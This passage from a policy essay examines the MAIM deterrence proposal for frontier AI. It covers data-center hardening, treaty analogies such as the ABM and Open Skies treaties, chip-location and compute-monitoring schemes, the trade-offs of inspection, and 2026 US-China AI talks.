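A moderate change in any of them is enough to make an immediate strike a bad idea, but protection that is still under construction gives the rival a reason to attack before it is finished. Counters to AI weapons don't have this drawback, because a state that expects to have them by the time a rival's system is ready has less to fear from it and less reason to strike today. They are also the only measure in the table that a worried state can take on its own without touching anyone's data centers, though nobody knows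 how well they would work against weapons that don't exist yet.

### How a hardened race looks from outside

The main objection to heavily protecting data centers is that a rival may see it as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque and heavily hardened race would invite panic. They expect an especially strong reaction from a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia. If it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models, it might prefer outright war.

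Mueller replies, in effect, that a protected data center threatens no one. Most protective measures give their owner little offensive power, unlike missiles or bombers. That is true of the physical protection itself, but protection can still alarm rivals if it lets the owner finish something dangerous. The superpowers limited missile defenses in 1972 partly for this reason.

Protection should also look less suspicious the more innocent reasons there are for it, and there are many. The UAE is splitting up its campus because Iran attacked the country, Microsoft linked its sites to get enough land and power, and every AI company has to guard against theft. A government that read each of these measures as preparation for world domination would nearly always be wrong. Concealment is harder to explain. This is a weakness in Mazarr's plan, because he wants the United States to hide parts of its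 AI industry and also to know as much as possible about China's. If Beijing adopted the same plan, each side would see less of the other, and the suspicion he wants to reduce would probably grow.

In the opening chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster race could be safer if it were more transparent. Miles Brundage disagrees about speed in the next chapter, arguing that companies and governments cut corners on safety when they hurry. But states could reduce the ambiguity that concerns Kreps without making themselves vulnerable, since a state could let others see its data centers and still have enough of them to survive an attack.

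Protecting data centers without hiding them seems to avoid the worst of both positions. Linking several known campuses makes a strike less likely to succeed, and the rival can still see them about as well as before. If the buildings already exist, they can also be linked quickly, which leaves little time to attack before the work is done. A bunker is the most provocative choice, because the digging is visible for years and everyone knows that the opportunity to strike ends when the bunker is finished. MAIM's supporters would threaten to attack a half-built bunker, which is the strike that the closing-window example predicts.

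Resilient sites would have a drawback even if they put an end to preventive attacks, since nobody outside could then stop a project that really was about to go wrong. Whether they are worth building therefore depends on more than the risk of war. Delaney's estimates imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China both expects to be disempowered and sets American AI back by at least six months, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. He does not say how often that would end in war, but it is a large risk for a policy meant to bring stability.

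A successful MAIM would buy time to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making advanced AI reliably do what people intend. Delaney compares this slow path, which leads to a future that America and China share, with a fast path that has a lower chance of solving alignment and leads to an American-dominated future. The value of each path is the chance of solving alignment multiplied by the value of the future it leads to. If the extra time raises the chance from 40% to 70%, and an American government considers the shared future 80% as good as the American-dominated one, the slow path is worth 0.56 and the fast one 0.40. The government should then prefer MAIM as long as the risk of a ruinous war stays below about 29%. If alignment is easier, and the extra time only raises the chance from 80% to 90%, the slow path is worth 0.72 and the fast one 0.80, so MAIM would be the worse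 choice for that government even with no risk of war.

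## Keeping sites visible by agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave their own cities exposed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited each side to two missile-defense sites, and a later protocol cut this to one, because a country that could block retaliation might strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar understandings about data centers. They consider fortifying a large campus unwise anyway, but worry that even a rumor of it could alarm a rival.

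The ABM Treaty also protected each side's ability to observe the other. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal anything the treaty limited. Most owners of AI sites would give up little by making a similar promise, because they already advertise their campuses.

States could easily verify a ban on bunkers, since satellite images would show the digging. But the ban would not cover other ways to make a project hard to stop, such as strong cybersecurity, which can't be judged from orbit, or linking existing campuses, which requires no bunker. It would also leave sites open to attack by third parties. The UAE is redesigning its campus because of Iran, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not stop Iranian drones. The ABM Treaty allowed limited defenses, and states could adopt a similar compromise by permitting shelters that stop drones but banning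 caverns deep enough to survive a major power's weapons.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that mutual nuclear vulnerability resulted far more from the physics of missile defense than from any American desire to remain vulnerable. The ABM Treaty mostly confirmed a weakness that neither side knew how to remove, and the United States withdrew in 2002 when it wanted larger defenses. A project's computing is easier to protect than a city, because linking campuses adds very little to their cost. An agreement to keep computing exposed would therefore have to restrain states that could readily protect it.

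### Remote sites and overflights

Hendrycks and colleagues also advise building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. An attack would then kill fewer people, which might keep it from growing into a wider war. The lower death toll would also make an attack easier to order. That makes the threat more believable, which MAIM's supporters can count as a benefit only if the attacker is right about which site is dangerous.

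The proposal for mutual observation draws on the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. The treaty allowed cameras that showed details down to 30 cm, which is about what Epoch AI needs to count the fans on a cooling unit. Commercial satellites already provide images that sharp. Overflights would be more useful for thermal images, which can show whether a building is running. The treaty allowed those too. Neither kind of image shows what the chips are computing.

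### Concentrating chips on purpose

The commenter close to the MAIM paper, writing under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that states might centralize their computing even when they no longer need to, because they prefer the stability of mutual vulnerability. States would have to consent to this. A state can threaten a rival's half-built bunker, but it can hardly force the rival to gather dispersed chips, because those are the chips it is least able to threaten.

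Keeping each project on a single campus would be a small sacrifice as long as companies prefer to do so anyway. The sacrifice would grow once a project needed more than about 10 gigawatts, the point at which Epoch AI expects companies to divide the work among campuses. The agreement could then allow several campuses if the owner declared them all.

Deciding which chips to gather is harder. An agreement covering only sites above 100 megawatts would miss smaller sites that could still complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but one covering every site big enough for such a run would include many ordinary data centers. Wildeford and Delaney mention the related idea of making AI infrastructure more specialized. If only certain campuses could do frontier training, observers could infer something about a site's purpose from its location, but owners could no longer switch a building between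 training and serving customers.

Even a concentrated, unprotected campus can be too dangerous to attack if a government threatens all-out retaliation against any maiming attack. The commenter calls such a threat "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. A government can issue the threat quickly and without building anything, so an agreement that only restricted construction would not keep sites vulnerable.

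### Checking where chips are

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend adding geolocation to AI chips by updating their built-in software, mainly to stop smuggling. One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. A signal covers about 200 km of optical fiber per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so

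maximum distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds / 2.

A reply after 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 400 km of the server. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Servers in several places can narrow down the location. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to reply from elsewhere.

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that could help owners verify the location of its chips. Smugglers would not install it. A treaty could make such checks compulsory, but only for chips whose makers took part. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy with a license, as it tries to build its own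 supply. If that continues, Washington will learn less and less about Chinese computing from these checks unless Huawei adopts them too.

### Checking what chips compute

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, describes a possible monitoring agreement. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations and carry it out only under monitoring. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large clusters to keep records that would reveal tampering. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and request access to a site when they didn't match. The two governments would agree beforehand on the consequences of a breach, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access, which are much milder than sabotage. The agreement would protect them only from surprise, since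 neither would promise to stop at any level of capability.

The records would have to be very complete. An undeclared 90-day run of 10^26 operations would use about 3% of Colossus 2, so inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of its computing to rule one out. For a run of 10^25 operations, the threshold Anthropic recommends for American law, they would have to account for 99.7%. They might manage that with a log of every job, but not with measurements of electricity use.

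Daley notes that detecting a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He therefore wants monitoring during the run and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AI do some of the inspecting, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. The AI would examine code and commands inside the data center and might report only whether the site was creating new destabilizing models, whereas a human inspector could remember other details and pass them on. The host would have to trust that the AI sent out nothing else, and the other government would have to trust that the host had not deceived the AI. The AI would also need to recognize a dangerous project. Even METR's investigators could not reach a firm conclusion from Anthropic's internal data, so a yes-or-no report might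 leave out a lot of uncertainty.

The paper also mentions joint off-switches, which would let states halt a project together instead of sabotaging it. Most of these tools don't exist yet in a form that two rival governments could use.

| Method | What it could show or do | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, construction, signs of operation | In everyday use |
| Thermal overflights | Whether a site is running | Used under Open Skies, a proposal for AI sites |
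| Chip-location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Optional software for Nvidia's customers |
| Monitored records of chip use | Whether a large run is under way | Proposal |
| Reports that reveal only compliance | The same, with fewer secrets disclosed | Researchers have tested methods on six narrow tasks |
| AI inspectors | Whether a site is building dangerous models | Proposal |
| Joint off-switches | Halt a project without an attack | Proposal |

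### Can a threat win inspections?

In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis argues that threatening sabotage to win inspections is circular, since a state needs inspections to know what to sabotage. The state could avoid this problem by threatening things it can already identify, such as harmless AI projects or assets unconnected with AI. Abecassis calls this seemingly unprecedented and notes that states have reason to resist such blackmail. He adds that any openness won this way would need the utmost scrutiny before anyone trusted it.

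Espionage can supply some of the missing information. States can also agree to inspect each other's sites without threatening anyone, as Washington and Moscow did in their treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles. The owner of a harmless data center benefits from inspection because a clean report makes a mistaken attack less likely. If nearly everyone accepts inspection, refusing it becomes suspicious.

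In the earlier example, a rival has 500 large sites, 2 of them dangerous. If the owners of both dangerous sites refuse inspection and the owners of 90% of the harmless sites accept, 52 sites remain uninspected, and each has only a 4% chance of being dangerous. If the owners of 99% of the harmless sites accept, about 7 remain, and the chance rises to 29%. Inspections can therefore break the circle that Abecassis describes, but only if very few innocent owners refuse. Many would have good reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets or military work.

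### An earlier red line

Abecassis proposes drawing the red line at making or concentrating advanced chips. This would avoid the circularity, because a rival can monitor both without being given access. He accepts that this means preventing advanced AI development altogether instead of deterring only its last and most dangerous stage, and that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

A limit of 100 megawatts per site would rule out all of the more than 350 announced campuses that Uptime Intelligence has counted, nearly all of them presumably commercial. It would still permit a run of 10^26 operations at a smaller site.

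A line at fabrication would be the easiest to watch because there are so few factories, but it would do nothing about the 20 million AI chips that already exist. If these are on average as fast as an H100, they could complete about 600 runs of 10^26 operations at the same time. The line would have been more effective several years ago, but it could still limit the much larger projects that an intelligence recursion may need, especially as old chips wear out.

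States could also treat a concentration of chips as grounds for inspection rather than sabotage. A large campus would be legal if its owner admitted inspectors, and only a refusal would be a violation. Rivals can see both the campus and the refusal from outside. This would forbid far less than Abecassis's version, but it would work only if inspectors could determine the campus's purpose on terms the owner would accept.

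### What inspections give away

Keeping sites visible by agreement may have serious drawbacks. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the trade-off that often prevents arms control. One side needs transparency to be sure that the other is complying, but the same transparency can reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in an arms race or a war.

For AI, the danger is that inspections could help a rival copy technology or choose targets. Inspectors who checked how a cluster was used might learn how a laboratory organizes its training. Daley adds that they could learn how quickly the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Limiting each report to yes or no would largely prevent copying, because a year of daily reports would contain only 365 bits, far too few to hold a model's weights or a training method.

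It would do much less about targeting, because the single bit might be that this is the site to attack. In most arms control, help with targeting is an unwanted side effect of inspection. Under MAIM, it is part of the purpose. A proponent of MAIM could answer that this also protects everyone else's data centers, since an attacker that knows which site is dangerous has less reason to hit the others. That would benefit a country with nothing to hide, but a country with a dangerous project would be agreeing to identify it as a target.

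Better monitoring technology may not remove the problem, and it can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley warns that AI able to detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, particularly if a rival compared them with the laboratory's electricity use and hiring. A government that fears this will release less data. Its rival will then be less certain about compliance and ask for more access, which makes the first government more fearful.

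Daley's remedy is "filterability," meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. He considers it a conjecture that this can work for frontier computing against a hostile state. Filterability also cannot restrict what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere and combine with the official reports.

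### Civil and military uses

In their chapter of the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civil and military uses look alike and are so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that checking them would expose too many other secrets. They reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for this reason. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces, but an inspector of a leading AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it.

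Data centers seem a somewhat easier case than AI in general. Daley places them between missile silos, which are large, fixed and distinctive, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A training cluster is as conspicuous from the outside as a silo, but its hardware, like the fermenter, can serve different purposes.

Vaynman and Volpe point out that governments can make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fueled rockets above ground. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would give military AI distinctive hardware, watermarks or safety procedures.

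This would help MAIM less than it first appears. A commercial laboratory could start an intelligence recursion without any connection to a weapon, so the distinction that matters to MAIM is between kinds of civil AI work. The missile example suggests a version that would fit, in which states would allow large-scale automated AI research only at designated campuses and treat the same work anywhere else as a violation. Inspectors would still have to look for such work elsewhere, but they would not need to decide whether each project was dangerous.

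National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues more broadly that arms-control verification methods, which count and cap weapons, do not fit a general-purpose technology, and that the real contest is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. Yet chips and power plants are among the easier things to count. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes more hopefully that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements could become as manageable as those in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing affordable ways to check hardware without revealing secrets, which Daley still finds unproven.

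### How much certainty is enough

Daley thinks states should aim to detect serious cheating early enough to respond, since no inspection system can prove that nothing is hidden. States would have to decide how large a run the system must catch, how quickly, and with what probability. These choices are partly political, and opponents of an agreement can always demand a stricter standard.

During the nuclear test-ban negotiations, a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of the ban assumed the conditions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of being caught. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed the most intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could similarly cover the giant campuses that satellites can see anyway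 and leave out the work inside them.

Experts can narrow such disputes by testing methods before politicians take positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants a similar effort for AI but thinks it would have to work in much shorter cycles.

His scheme also depends on both sides wanting to avoid surprise. A state that expects a brief lead to become permanent would weaken its own position by giving warning. MAIM is meant for situations where states fear that a lead might be decisive, which is when the leader has the least reason to accept inspections. Supporters of MAIM would say that the threat of sabotage changes the leader's mind, but then the agreement depends on the threat again. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic and argue in *A Game-Theory Basis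 for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country.

### Talks between the United States and China

Arms control in general has come to rely less on inspections. Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight and that verified compliance has been declining for thirty years. New START, the last treaty that required Washington and Moscow to let each other monitor their strategic nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026, as Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*.

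The United States and China nevertheless agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can also read those remarks, which illustrate the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

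China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed on a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. If the channel works, it could reduce one of MAIM's dangers, because a government whose training run had failed for unknown reasons could ask its rival about it before retaliating.

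On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation while Xi called for U.S.-China coordination on safety. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

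These commitments concern incidents, testing and military decisions, but do not require either country to declare its data centers, admit inspectors or leave its sites unfortified. Any red line would require the two governments to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, and better testing could eventually help them do so.

American chip policy may be making Chinese computing harder to see. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne quotes Bessent saying this remote access "has been curtailed." The restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but also push them toward using Huawei chips in Chinese buildings. American suppliers keep no records there, and an American location check would not work. Trump and Xi plan to meet again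 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.
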